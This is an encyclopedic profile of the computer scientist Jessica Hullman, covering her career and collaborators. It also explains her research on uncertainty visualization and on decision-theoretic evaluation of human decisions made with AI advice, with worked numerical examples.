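# Jessica Hullman: career, research and public views

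## Education, appointments and collaborators

Jessica Hullman is an American computer scientist who holds the Ginni Rometty professorship at Northwestern University. She became known for her work on uncertainty visualization, the design of charts that show both an estimate or forecast and how far off it could be. In the 2020s her work has moved toward the decisions people make with help from AI systems. Throughout her career she has also worked in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design systems that suit them, and in metascience, the study of how scientists work and which practices make their results credible.

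Showing how likely a number is to be wrong, and by how much, is harder than showing the number itself with a bar or a point, because the reader has to think about a range of outcomes at once. Padilla, Kay and Hullman (2020) write in *Uncertainty Visualization*, a handbook chapter, that both novices and experts find this kind of reasoning difficult. So designers can't assume that readers will use this information well just because a chart includes it.

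### Education and early research

Hullman studied the humanities before turning to computing. She earned a bachelor's degree in comparative studies, with a focus on religion, from Ohio State University in 2003, and then a Master of Fine Arts in writing and poetics from Naropa University in Boulder, Colorado, where she wrote a thesis on the artist Bruce Nauman. Hullman (2025) does not list the Naropa degree in her CV. In 2008 she earned a master's degree from the University of Michigan School of Information, specializing in information analysis and retrieval. During those years she also taught courses in Russian and English as a graduate instructor and worked as a quantitative analyst at a company in Ann Arbor. In early 2009 she wrote two guest posts for Google's analytics blog about motion charts, which animate data over time. She later used animation in the hypothetical outcome plot, the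 chart type most closely associated with her research.

She stayed at Michigan for her doctorate, under the computer scientist Eytan Adar. Her committee also included Paul Resnick, who later co-wrote the first paper on hypothetical outcome plots with Adar, and Priti Shah, a psychologist who studies how people understand graphs. The CV lists the PhD under 2014 and the postdoctoral fellowship that followed under the same year, while her Northwestern University faculty page, *Jessica Hullman*, has 2013 for the PhD and 2015 for the fellowship. The PhD dates may differ only because of the time between finishing a dissertation and receiving the degree.

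The dissertation, *Understanding and Supporting Trade-offs in the Design of Communicative Visualizations*, examined the compromises a designer faces when making charts for an audience, rather than the charts an analyst makes for private use. In the same years, she wrote *Visualization Rhetoric* (2011) with Nicholas Diakopoulos, on framing, or how a designer's choices about what to include, emphasize and annotate can steer a reader's interpretation of the data. A 2013 paper with researchers at Microsoft, where she had been an intern, examined narrative sequence, the order in which a presentation shows its charts.

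Hullman's other early work focused more on readers than on designers. In a 2011 paper, she, Adar and Shah argued that a chart can sometimes benefit readers by making them work a little. In another, they examined how information about other people's answers affects the judgments a person makes from a chart. Hullman also helped build two newsroom tools: Contextifier (2013), which automatically annotated stock charts, and NewsViews (2014), which produced custom maps for news stories. All of this work reflects her interest in what readers bring to a chart and what they take away from it, and most of her later research on uncertainty starts from that interest.

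### Appointments

Hullman spent 2014 at the University of California, Berkeley, as a postdoctoral fellow with Maneesh Agrawala, a computer scientist who works on graphics and visualization. Tableau, which makes charting software, funded the fellowship. In 2015 she became an assistant professor at the University of Washington Information School, with an adjunct post in computer science.

Northwestern hired her in 2018 as an assistant professor of computer science and journalism. Much of her early software had been for news, and her first grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), in 2016, was for helping journalists and readers make sense of scientific information. At Northwestern she taught a course on data analysis for journalists until 2021, and that year she was general chair of Computation+Journalism, a conference on computing in the news business. Her CV does not list the journalism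 title after her promotion to associate professor in 2020.

Hullman became a Ginni Rometty Professor in 2021 and a full professor in 2024. IBM established the chair in honor of Rometty, its former chief executive and a Northwestern trustee, according to the university's *Northwestern Computer Science Recognizes Faculty Promotions*. In 2022 Hullman held visiting posts at Microsoft Research in New York and at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, a center for theoretical computer science, where she was a law and society fellow. She has been a faculty fellow at Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research since 2024.

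### The two research groups

For most of this period Hullman's group was the Midwest Uncertainty Collective, or MU Collective, which she directed with Matthew Kay. The group describes its mission as combating "misinterpretations and overconfidence in data" with charts and interactive tools that fit the way people think. Its overview, *Projects*, includes work on the uncertainty that comes from an analyst's own choices. Two competent people can clean the same data differently, or pick different statistical models, and reach different answers, and the usual margin of error does not reflect this. Other work concerns prior beliefs, meaning what a reader thought before seeing the data. The group also works on automating chart design, including a system that turns unfamiliar measurements into local comparisons, so that a reader in Chicago learns that 59 acres is about twice the size of Millennium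 Park.

Kay and Hullman began working together in Seattle. He was finishing a doctorate at the University of Washington on uncertainty in everyday sensing and prediction when she arrived there, and their first joint paper, on bus arrival times, came out in 2016. He then moved to Michigan. They were still at different universities in 2019, when they appeared together on the Data Stories podcast episode *Visualizing uncertainty with Jessica Hullman and Matthew Kay*. Academic Tree's *Matthew Kay* lists him at Northwestern, Hullman's university, from 2020.

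Hullman no longer mentions the collective when she describes her own work. Her Northwestern page in June 2026 named only the Epistemic Decisions Lab, which she directs, as did the first-person biography accompanying the Data Skeptic podcast episode *Uncertainty Representations* in September. Yet the collective's home page still listed her and Matthew Kay as directors in March 2026, and Kay's faculty page, Northwestern University's *Matthew Kay*, still listed him as co-director in June. As of autumn 2026, the collective exists at least nominally, while Hullman presents her current research and students under the lab's name. Neither she nor Kay appears to have announced a closure or a departure. The listings are weak evidence that the collective is still active, since web pages often stay up after a group disbands.

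### Collaborators and students

Kay contributed statistical methods that people can use and software for applying them. MU Collective's *Software and Demo* credits him with two packages for the statistical language R: tidybayes, which helps analysts incorporate Bayesian models into an ordinary data analysis, and ggdist, which draws distributions and uncertainty. Such software extends the practical reach of the research by giving analysts a way to make new kinds of charts that it finds work better.

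Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, has been Hullman's most visible collaborator outside Northwestern. She wrote a guest post for his blog, *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*, as early as April 2013, and visited his Columbia course on statistical communication and graphics as a guest expert in September 2014. Most of their joint writing dates from 2020 onward. It includes a *WIRED* article on whether a chart is more like a detective story or a police report, a paper on the incentives of election forecasters, and a 2021 article arguing that software for exploring data needs a theory of how people draw inferences from graphs. Gelman contributed a statistician's view of the purpose of graphs, and several of Hullman's later papers treat a chart as a check on a statistical model, showing where the model and the data differ.

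Hullman now writes regularly for the blog, opening her posts with "This is Jessica". She was still writing there in late 2026, when *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* reviewed the evidence on an AI-text detector's error rates. She also worked with Gelman, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and others to compare the mistakes that researchers make in psychology and machine learning. She and Gelman wrote *Recursion*, a play with a computer science theme, which was performed at an academic conference in 2024.

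Jason Hartline, a Northwestern colleague who works between computer science and economics, brought game theory and the economics of information. Their first joint paper, in 2021, applied the idea of an equilibrium to charts, for cases where people act on a display and their actions in turn change what it ought to show. Hartline's influence is clearest in the later work on how to judge decisions. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, built their definition of a decision problem from statistical decision theory and information economics. (Hullman's CV and faculty page carry the same paper under an earlier title, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*.)

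Her former doctoral students worked on much of the research in between. Yea-Seul Kim, who finished at Washington in 2020, studied asking readers to draw what they expect the data to look like before showing them the data. The collective reports that this can improve people's understanding and memory of the data. Kim was also first author of a 2019 paper that used Bayesian inference, the mathematical rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, as a standard for how much a chart should change a reader's mind.

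Alex Kale began working with Hullman in Seattle in 2017 and followed her to Northwestern as a visiting scholar in 2020. Kale studied the mental shortcuts people use to judge the size of an effect from a chart. According to the University of Chicago, Kale is now an assistant professor there, leads the Data Cognition Lab and won an NSF CAREER award in 2026.

Priyanka Nanayakkara, who finished at Northwestern in 2024, extended the group's research to privacy. Nanayakkara and Hullman studied differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise to published statistics to limit what anyone can learn about any one person. The US Census Bureau's use of it for census data set off a public dispute, which the two wrote about for *Slate* in 2021 and in a 2022 research paper. The topic suits researchers who study uncertainty because the agency adds error on purpose and then has to explain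 it. Nanayakkara also led studies of the statements AI researchers write about the possible social effects of their work.

Through 2016, Hullman put her name early in the author order on student papers for which she was the main faculty mentor. Since 2017 she has put it last, so last place on a recent paper usually means that she supervised the project.

### Awards, service and current focus

In 2018 the NSF gave Hullman a $524,000 CAREER award, its main grant for junior faculty, for work on charts that take account of what users expect to see. In 2019 Microsoft chose her as one of five early-career faculty fellows in computer science. The fellowship paid $100,000 a year for two years, according to Northwestern University's *Hullman Receives Microsoft Research Faculty Fellowship*. In the company's announcement, Microsoft Research's *Investing in leading minds*, Hullman complained that designers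 too often build data analysis systems that are "agnostic to a user's prior knowledge and preferences". Both awards supported the idea that a system can help people reason better if it takes account of what they already believe.

Her prizes for individual papers come from CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, and IEEE VIS, the leading one on visualization. Both accept roughly a quarter of submissions, and in these fields a conference paper counts about as much as a journal article does elsewhere. Kim's paper on readers' predictions won a best paper award at CHI in 2017, and Kale's on judging effect sizes won the top award in the information visualization track of VIS in 2020. In 2023, VIS gave a best paper award to a study of how election forecast charts affected emotion, trust and the intention to vote in the 2022 US midterms. Hullman was one of its ten authors. Eight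 more of her papers received honorable mentions between 2011 and 2024.

Most of Hullman's research funding has come from the NSF, about $2.4 million over four grants. The largest was $1.2 million in 2022, shared with Kay, for tools that help analysts reason about their own assumptions. The US Navy provided roughly another $500,000 for joint projects with a software company, and Google, Adobe and Amazon have given smaller sums. The Amazon award, in 2025, is the latest on her CV. She has since published papers at ICLR and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, but has apparently won no new prizes since January 2025.

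Hullman was program chair in 2023 of FAccT, the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing systems, and has been on its steering committee since then. She was an associate editor of the main visualization journal from 2021 to 2024 and a scientific adviser to the US Census in 2022. Outside academia, she has mostly spoken and written about how to communicate the uncertainty in forecasts. She spoke about it to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in October 2020 and to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in March 2022. She also gave keynotes in Zurich in 2019 and Stockholm in 2022, at conferences that the US Federal Reserve Board organized with European and Canadian central banks. During the pandemic she made similar points for general readers in *Scientific American* and, with the economist Allison Schrager, in *National Review*.

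On her faculty page in 2026, Hullman describes her research as developing methods to evaluate and improve AI systems that people use for decision-making and science. She asks when an AI system's output (a prediction, explanation, uncertainty estimate or judgment) provides "valid and useful evidence for downstream decisions". Her current projects cover AI-assisted decisions; complementarity, in which a person and an AI system together decide better than either does alone; language models as evidence about human behavior; and AI systems for research and data analysis. She grounds this work in Bayesian decision theory, a formal account of how an ideal agent would revise its beliefs and choose an action. She also describes a continuing interest in metascience and statistical reform, but does not use the word "visualization" in the description.

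## Showing uncertainty as possible outcomes

Hullman's best-known claim about charts is that people judge uncertainty better when they can see and count possible outcomes than when they have to interpret an interval. An interval, such as the error bar that scientists draw above and below an average, reduces a distribution to two numbers. To use those numbers to judge whether a treatment will help them or whether they will miss the bus, readers have to know what the bar represents, assume a shape for the distribution, and do arithmetic that hardly anyone can do in their head. When the chart shows outcomes instead, they only have to count. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, based this argument on psychological research in which people reasoned better with counts than with probabilities. They added that separate intervals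 for two quantities don't show whether the quantities rise and fall together, which can greatly change the answer.

### Making the charts

Suppose two groups of people take a test. Group A averages 50 points and group B averages 55. Scores in both groups follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically fall from the average, so about two thirds of group A score between 40 and 60.

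To make a hypothetical outcome plot of these scores, a designer:

1. draws one score at random from each group, say 47 for A and 58 for B;
2. plots the two scores as short lines on an axis that never changes;
3. repeats this with new draws, making one frame each time;
4. plays the frames in sequence, at about two and a half per second.

B beats A in about 64 of every 100 frames. For randomly drawn scores, B's score minus A's averages 5 points, with a standard deviation of about 14 (the square root of 10² + 10²), and a normal distribution with those values lies above zero 64% of the time. A viewer can estimate this percentage by watching and counting. Among viewers who count without error, 95% would come within 19 percentage points of the true value after 25 frames, and within about 9 after 100.

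The quantile dotplot, which came out of Kay and Hullman's first joint paper in 2016, does a similar job without animation. The designer divides the distribution into equally likely slices, say 20, places a dot at the middle value of each, and stacks neighboring dots into columns. Each dot then stands for a 5% chance. In a dotplot of group B's scores, six dots lie above 60, so a reader puts the chance of scoring over 60 at 30%, close to the exact figure of 31%. Two such plots side by side don't directly show how often B beats A. To show that, the designer would plot B's score minus A's, and 13 of the 20 dots would lie above zero.

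Now suppose a researcher tests 100 people in each group and draws the usual chart, with a 95% confidence interval around each average. Each interval's width depends on the standard error, which measures how far an estimated average is likely to be from the true one. The standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people in the group, here 10/√100, or 1. The intervals extend 1.96 standard errors each way, so A's runs from about 48 to 52 and B's from about 53 to 57.

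The chance that someone from B will outscore someone from A is still 64 in 100, but because the intervals around the two averages do not overlap, a reader could easily conclude that it will almost always happen. Testing 10,000 people per group would shrink the standard error to 0.1 and make the intervals very narrow, but the chance would stay at 64 in 100, because more data makes the average more certain without making individuals more alike. A prediction interval, which extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the average, shows where individual scores fall. It runs from about 30 to 70 for A and about 35 to 75 for B, which is nearly the same range.

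### The 2015 experiment

Hullman and colleagues tested hypothetical outcome plots on 288 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants read that scientists had measured chemicals in vials of seawater. A third saw animated hypothetical outcome plots, a third saw error bars, and a third saw violin plots, in which the width of a shape shows how common each value is. The error bars covered 95% of the individual vials, so participants could read them without knowing about standard errors. Each person saw four charts of one chemical, four of two chemicals and one of three. For the charts with more than one chemical, they estimated how many times out of 100 the amount of chemical B would be the largest.

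The table gives the average error in percentage points. The last column is the calculated error of someone who answers "50" every time, and was not part of the experiment.

| Question | Correct answer | Hypothetical outcome plots | Violin plots | Error bars | Always answering 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B above A, heavy overlap | 59 | 11 | 37 | 38 | 9 |
| B above A, some overlap | 76 | 13 | 35 | 42 | 26 |
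| B above A, little overlap | 96 | 9 | 45 | 54 | 46 |
| B above A, amounts rise and fall together | 85 | 10 | 63 | 60 | 35 |
| B above both A and C | 66 | 14 | 37 | 36 | 16 |

People who saw the animated plots answered all five questions much more accurately. But people who saw the static charts did so badly that the result is a little hard to interpret. Those with error bars would have done better on every question by ignoring the chart and answering 50. Many of them gave answers below 50 even though B's average was visibly higher, so they were probably confused about the question as well as imprecise. The researchers suspected a fault in their instructions, but checked and found none.

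The animation had no general advantage on charts of a single chemical. When the amounts varied widely, people who watched it misjudged the average by 9.6 units, compared with 4.2 with violin plots and 2.1 with error bars, which mark the average with a line.

The study also drew a hostile review, Perceptual Edge's *HOPs, Skips, and Jumps to Silly Visualizations*, which called it "nonsense" and its authors naive about how people use charts in practice. A reasonable objection along these lines is that if the reader's question is how often B beats A, a designer can print the answer or plot the difference between the two. Hullman and colleagues had considered this and thought that tailoring the chart to the question would be a kind of cheating, since a general-purpose chart has to serve questions its designer did not foresee. That is a good defense for a chart that people will explore, but a weaker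 one for a news graphic meant to make a single point.

### Catching the bus

In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018), Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, including Hullman and Kay, used a modified version of OneBusAway, a real transit app, to test whether better estimates lead to better decisions. They analyzed the choices of 408 people, who each decided up to 40 times when to leave for a bus. In one scenario, participants earned 8 coins for each minute of television at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute at the bus stop. The coins were converted into real money. After each decision, a simulated bus arrived and participants saw the result, so they could learn from experience.

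Each person used one of ten displays. One display showed only a predicted arrival time, and the others added uncertainty as text, intervals, curves or dots. The researchers scored each choice by dividing its expected payoff by the best possible payoff. This method is close to the rational benchmark that Hullman later applied to charts more generally.

By the last trial, people who saw 50-dot plots reached about 97% of the optimal payoff, 5 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 8) more than people who saw no uncertainty. The dot-plot group was also more consistent from one decision to the next.

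Two other results fit Hullman's position less well. A cumulative curve, which shows the chance that the bus has yet to come at each moment, did nearly as well as the dots, even though it has nothing to count. A sentence giving the time by which the rider could be 99% sure of catching the bus matched the 20-dot plot on average, though its users were less consistent. A sentence giving the time for an 85% chance did barely better than showing no uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a sentence fixes one level of risk, while the right level depends on the consequences of missing the bus. Dots and curves let people look up whichever chance matters to them. If so, dotplots may work partly because they show the whole distribution, and not only because people can count the dots.

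### Error bars that mislead about treatments

Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, used a game to study the confusion between standard error and standard deviation. Participants were to slide a boulder across ice against an equally skilled rival for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars", and could rent a special boulder that tended to slide farther. The standard boulder slid 100 meters on average and the special one 104, both with a standard deviation of about 15. The special boulder would therefore win 57% of the time, so renting it was worth 17.5 Ice Dollars to someone who cared only about the expected payoff.

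The researchers recruited 2,400 people and analyzed the 1,743 who passed an attention check. When the caption matched the chart, people who saw 95% confidence intervals thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time and offered 80 Ice Dollars for it. Those who saw prediction intervals said 67% and offered 50. Both groups overestimated the benefit, but the first treated a small advantage as nearly certain. When the captions described both kinds of interval, the difference in offers shrank from 30 to 18 Ice Dollars (72 against 54), which suggests that a careful caption is a weak remedy.

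A second experiment, with another 2,400 recruits, added animated hypothetical outcome plots, confidence intervals on a wider axis, and a stronger boulder that would win 76% of the time. For the weaker boulder, people offered 88 Ice Dollars with the original confidence intervals, 70 with the wider axis, 52 with prediction intervals and 49 with hypothetical outcome plots. Participants then drew the distances they expected, and those who had seen confidence intervals drew distributions that were much too narrow.

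The animated plots and the prediction intervals did not differ significantly in what people offered or in the chances they estimated. This fits poorly with the 2015 result, because the error bars in that experiment were also prediction intervals. Hofman and colleagues noticed that far fewer people gave answers below 50% than in 2015. They suspect that their procedure helped, because participants first stated their chances with the standard boulder, which were plainly 50%, and could then see that the special boulder's chances must be higher. If they are right, some of the animation's very large lead in 2015 came from helping people who were confused, which a simple warm-up question can also do.

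This evidence suggests that a static interval can be good enough if it shows how much individuals vary. The finding against confidence intervals is better supported, since it appeared in both experiments and seems to extend beyond lay readers. Hofman and Goldstein later ran three further experiments with Zhang, Heck and colleagues, and reported in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* that even experts confuse the two kinds of uncertainty. Confidence intervals are still useful, for instance to a policy maker who needs to know a treatment's average effect across a population.

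### Why designers leave uncertainty out

Most people who make charts for the public show neither kind. In *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty*, Hullman (2019) examined 612 charts that news, polling and economics organizations published online in one month. She judged that 449 of them encouraged readers to draw inferences beyond the data shown, and only 14 of those showed uncertainty visually. She then surveyed 90 people who regularly make charts for others and interviewed 13 influential designers and journalists.

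Of the 85 people who gave reasons for leaving uncertainty out of a chart, 62% did not want to confuse or overwhelm viewers, 47% lacked the information, 26% did not know how to calculate it, and 17% did not want to make the data look questionable. Interviewees described a chart as a way to deliver one clear message, and uncertainty as peripheral to it. They said that checking the data was their job, and that by the time a chart appeared, they or the scientists they worked with had already decided that the pattern was real. Several thought audiences trusted them to have done this, and one suspected that including methods and assumptions with a chart makes readers wonder what its author is hiding. Another said that people weren't using hypothetical outcome plots, and recalled an engineer who considered the problem solved because everyone could use them.

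Many of the same people told Hullman that designers ought to show uncertainty more often, and one interviewee felt "mildly guilty" about not doing so. Hullman doubted that another appeal to duty would achieve much, so she offered a logical argument. A chart might plot four points, the average political positions of Democrats and Republicans in 2004 and 2014. To decide whether the parties really moved apart, a viewer has to compare the shift with how much such averages vary by chance. If the chart doesn't show this variation, the viewer has to guess it. The same chart can then suggest dramatic polarization to someone who imagines very little variation and not much change to someone who imagines a lot. Hullman argues that readers have to think about uncertainty even when a chart leaves it out, and that any reasonable display narrows the range of their guesses.

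This is a strong reply to the idea that a bare chart delivers one clean message. But it shows at most that readers will agree with each other, and they can agree on something false. The people who saw confidence intervals in the boulder game mostly erred in the same direction. Hullman accepts part of this point, since she warns that authors may show whatever uncertainty is convenient and that readers often misread error bars. Her remedy is for authors to show the comparison they used to convince themselves. The designers' main worry was that uncertainty puts viewers off, but the survey recorded only how many of them believe this and did not test whether it is true. Hullman also recruited respondents through Twitter, so they may have cared more about uncertainty than most chart makers do.

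### What readers actually do

The most serious complication for Hullman's case came from her own group. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) studied what people look at when they read these charts. Participants ran a fantasy sports team that stood to win $3.17 million in play money and could hire a new player for $1 million. They saw predicted scores with and without the player, shown as intervals, hypothetical outcome plots, smooth density curves or 20-dot quantile dotplots. In half the trials, the researchers added lines marking the averages.

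In each trial, participants estimated how often out of 100 the team would score more with the player than without, and then decided whether to hire the player. Hiring paid off only if it raised the chance of winning by more than the cost divided by the prize, which was 1/3.17, or about 32 percentage points. The team started with a 50% chance of winning, so the player had to raise it to about 82%. That happened when the team would score more with the player at least 74% of the time.

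Kale and colleagues analyzed responses from 622 people. When the charts had no lines marking the averages, estimates were off by an average of 8.6 percentage points with dotplots, 12.4 with density curves, 14.0 with hypothetical outcome plots and 14.8 with intervals. Dotplots did well, as one would expect from Hullman's position. Hypothetical outcome plots were not reliably better than intervals, even though they show the answer directly as the share of frames in which one score beats the other.

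The participants' own accounts help to explain this. Of the 442 who described a usable strategy, 62% judged how far apart the two distributions were without mentioning their spread, and only 8% took the spread into account. Among the 121 who had watched the animation, only 19 counted how often the scores changed order, which is the best way to read it. About 29% of the 442 switched strategies partway through. The researchers suggest training readers, and they acknowledge that asking two questions per trial may have pushed people toward easier methods.

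The charts that led to the best estimates did not lead to the best decisions. Density curves without lines marking the averages led to the best hiring decisions when results for narrow and wide spreads were combined. When the spread was wide, people hired too readily with every type of chart. Many people who estimated poorly still made nearly optimal choices.

Kale and colleagues relate this to an old distinction in psychology between how likely a person thinks an event is and how much weight they give it when choosing. Another, simpler explanation may be that participants decided without working out how often one score would beat the other. The chart had a dotted line at the score needed to win, so they could check how much of the new distribution lay past it. The researchers also paid for good decisions but not for good estimates. Even so, the result casts doubt on a common practice in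 visualization research, including some of Hullman's, of measuring how accurately people read a chart and assuming that good decisions will follow.

Hullman seems to have become skeptical of such experiments in general. In the blog post *hullmans theorem of graphical perception* (2021), Gelman summarized her comments as a mock theorem that any experimental measure of graphical perception will inevitably fail to measure what it is meant to. He added that researchers should keep running the experiments.

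### A chart as a check on a model

If performance on a task is an unreliable guide to what people get from a chart, researchers need another way to explain how people read charts. Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, proposed that looking at a chart works like a statistical model check, in which an analyst simulates data from a model and looks for ways the real data differ. Hullman and Gelman think people do a rough version of this in their heads. They imagine what the data would look like if their expectations were right, and notice where the chart differs.

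Hullman and Gelman's examples include charts of house prices in Ames, Iowa. They suggest that a plot of price against floor area may call to mind a straight diagonal line, and that the interesting houses are those that stray from it. They argue that exploring data and confirming a finding both involve this kind of comparison with a model, contrary to a common view in statistics and software design that exploration is "model free" and models come in only at the confirmation stage. They had already outlined the practical consequences in *Interactive analysis needs theories of inference* (2020), a post on Gelman's blog. In their view, software should make the reference model explicit and draw it so that a mismatch is easy to see, such as a lopsided pattern where the model predicts a symmetrical one. Hypothetical outcome plots suit this purpose because their frames can show data that a model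 predicts.

The journal published responses alongside the article. Pfister, Wattenberg and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Gap between Informal Mental and Formal Statistical Models*, found the argument compelling. They distinguished its claim that people bring a mental model to a data set, which they thought likely, from its claim that some ways of using such a model are better than others. VanderPlas (2021), in *Designing Graphics Requires Useful Experimental Testing Frameworks*, was much more critical, calling the proposal "just another conceptual and theoretical framework" that is hard to test or falsify as presented.

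VanderPlas has a point. A reader might have any of countless models in mind, perhaps without being aware of it, so almost any reaction to a chart fits some version of the theory. Kale, Kay and Hullman had already met a similar problem in a pilot study for the fantasy sports experiment, when they couldn't infer people's strategies from their answers because different strategies predicted nearly the same answers. Kale later built a prototype called Exploratory Visual Modeling, in which analysts write down their provisional model and compare its predictions with the data on screen. Such a tool at least lets researchers know which model the analyst is checking.

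## Judging human decisions made with AI

In experiments on decisions made with AI, participants typically see an AI system's advice and make a choice, and researchers then conclude that they trusted the advice too much or too little. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2025), Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue that an experiment can support that conclusion only if it gave participants everything an ideal agent would need to find the right choice. Participants who don't know how often the AI errs, or whether a false alarm is worse than a miss, have to guess, so the results partly reflect how well their guesses match the researchers' assumptions.

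### The decision problem

Hullman and colleagues define a decision problem by five parts:

- the state, a fact that is unknown at the time of the choice;
- the prior, which is the probability of each state before any advice arrives;
- the signal, meaning the information shown, together with how often each signal occurs in each state;
- the actions available;
- the scoring rule, the formula that says how many points each action earns in each state.

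An ideal agent who knows all five combines the prior with the signal by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected score. The agent's average score over all signals is the rational benchmark. An agent who sees no signal can only pick the action that does best under the prior, and the score for that is the rational baseline. The value of information is the benchmark minus the baseline. With S(a, θ) for the score of action a in state θ, and v for the signal:

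- baseline = max over a of E[S(a, θ)]
- benchmark = E over v of (max over a of E[S(a, θ) | v])

Suppose an inspector has to say which machines have a fault, and 30 in every 100 do. A correct call scores 1 and a wrong one 0. An AI is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is a fault. Without the AI, the inspector does best by calling every machine sound, which scores 0.70 on average. The AI flags 24 of the 30 faulty machines and 14 of the 70 sound ones, so a flagged machine has a 63% chance of a fault and an unflagged one about 10%. The best policy is to follow the AI every time, which scores 0.80. The value of information is the difference between the two scores, 0.10. Inspectors who average 0.74 capture 40% of that value, because they are right only 4 percentage points more often than they could have been without the AI.

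Suppose the researchers don't mention how common faults are. An inspector who assumes that only 1 machine in 10 is faulty should ignore the flags, because 69% of flagged machines would then be sound. Or suppose the researchers don't explain the scoring, and an inspector assumes that missing a fault is ten times as bad as a false alarm. That inspector should call every machine faulty. Both inspectors would be reasoning perfectly from their assumptions, but the researchers would report that both had relied on the AI too little.

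### How many studies meet the standard

To see how often this happens, Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021, from an existing survey of the field. Seven dealt only with perceptions or matters of taste. In the other 39, researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of these gave participants enough information to identify the best response, 7 in every condition and 3 in some. Another 25 did not, and 4 papers were too vague to tell. Only 7 of the 39 used the same scoring rule to judge answers and to pay participants. In some studies, researchers gave participants wrong information by telling them how accurate the AI had been on test data, then showing them cases on which its accuracy was different.

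Two coauthors divided up the studies and discussed the hard cases, so the exact count depends on their judgment, but the gap is large enough that reclassifying a few studies would not change the conclusion. The other 29 experiments still have value. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that a randomized study can show that people were more accurate with an AI than without it, but it can't show that the people without it were biased.

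### Where the points go

In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), including Hullman and Hartline, separate two reasons people fall short of the benchmark. They imagine an ideal agent who sees only participants' answers and knows how often each answer went with each state. An inspector who misunderstood the task and always answered the opposite of the AI would score 0.20, but the agent could reverse those answers and score 0.80. This gap is optimization loss, because the inspector took in the information and failed only to use it correctly. An inspector who called every machine sound would show belief loss. The score would be 0.70, and the agent could not improve on it, because the answers contain no information about individual machines. Yes-or-no answers reveal little about beliefs, so Wu and colleagues suggest asking for probabilities as well.

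They applied the method to two earlier chart experiments. In Kale's fantasy sports game, where many people had made poor estimates but good hiring decisions, the estimates scored considerably better once the ideal agent reinterpreted them. People had apparently learned a lot from the charts but had trouble expressing it as the percentage the researchers asked for.

The bus experiment also looks different when compared with a rider who ignored the display and always left at the best fixed time. That rider would have earned 90% to 96% of the best possible payoff, depending on the scenario, so the 97% that users of the 50-dot plots reached is less impressive than it sounds. Their lead of 5 percentage points over people who saw no uncertainty is more impressive, because the fixed-time rider was only 4 to 10 points below the best possible payoff. Perfect use of the display would have raised an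 ideal rider's pay by just 2% to 7%, which gave participants little reason to study it closely.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the loss differently for AI advice. Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, but nobody knows which it is at the time. The definition also leads to contradictory diagnoses. If people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little, but if most of their mistakes come from accepting bad advice, they also seem to have relied on it too much.

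Guo and colleagues define reliance as how often people go with the AI when it disagrees with them. If the AI is right in 60 of 100 such disagreements over yes-or-no questions, a careful judge might be able to sort them into 50 cases where it is right 90% of the time and 50 where it is right 30% of the time. By following the AI only in the first group, the judge would get 80 right, compared with 60 for always following it. If real participants follow it 70 times and get 62 right, a careful judge who also had to follow it 70 times would get 72. The participants therefore lose 8 answers (80 minus 72) by following the AI too often, which is called reliance loss, and 10 (72 minus 62) by following it in the wrong cases, which is called discrimination loss.

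This distinction changed the reading of a well-known experiment on law school admission questions. Bansal and colleagues, who ran it, had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than an ideal agent would, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the shortfall was discrimination loss, so telling them to trust the AI less would hardly help. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal agent using both their judgments and the AI's could hardly beat the AI alone, so the study had little chance of finding complementarity.

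The method assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the AI's. It doesn't suit tasks such as estimating a price, where people can settle on a number in between.

### An early test of prediction sets

Showing an AI's uncertainty should help people who struggle to tell when it is wrong. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) tested one method, conformal prediction, with an older image classifier. The method replaces a single guess with a list of labels long enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, here 95%. The guarantee applies on average, and only to images like those the designers used for calibration.

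In the experiment, 600 participants each labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 labels. They saw either no AI predictions, the AI's top guess, its top ten guesses, or a prediction set. On ordinary images, people were less accurate with prediction sets than with the AI's top guesses. They were more accurate with the sets on images that the researchers had degraded with effects such as blur, frost or snow. This may be because, for the hardest degraded images, the sets included the right label 90% of the time, although they averaged 30 to 91 labels, while the top ten guesses included it only 20% to 60% of the time. Participants didn't seem to notice the benefit, since they were willing to pay about the same for every display.

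### What people and AI know separately

Better displays have limited benefit if the AI and the person have the same information. An AI that makes exactly the same mistakes as the inspector adds nothing, however accurate it is. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), rising scores on standard tests show that an AI's predictions are more valuable on their own, but an assisted person needs the AI's information to be more valuable in combination with their own.

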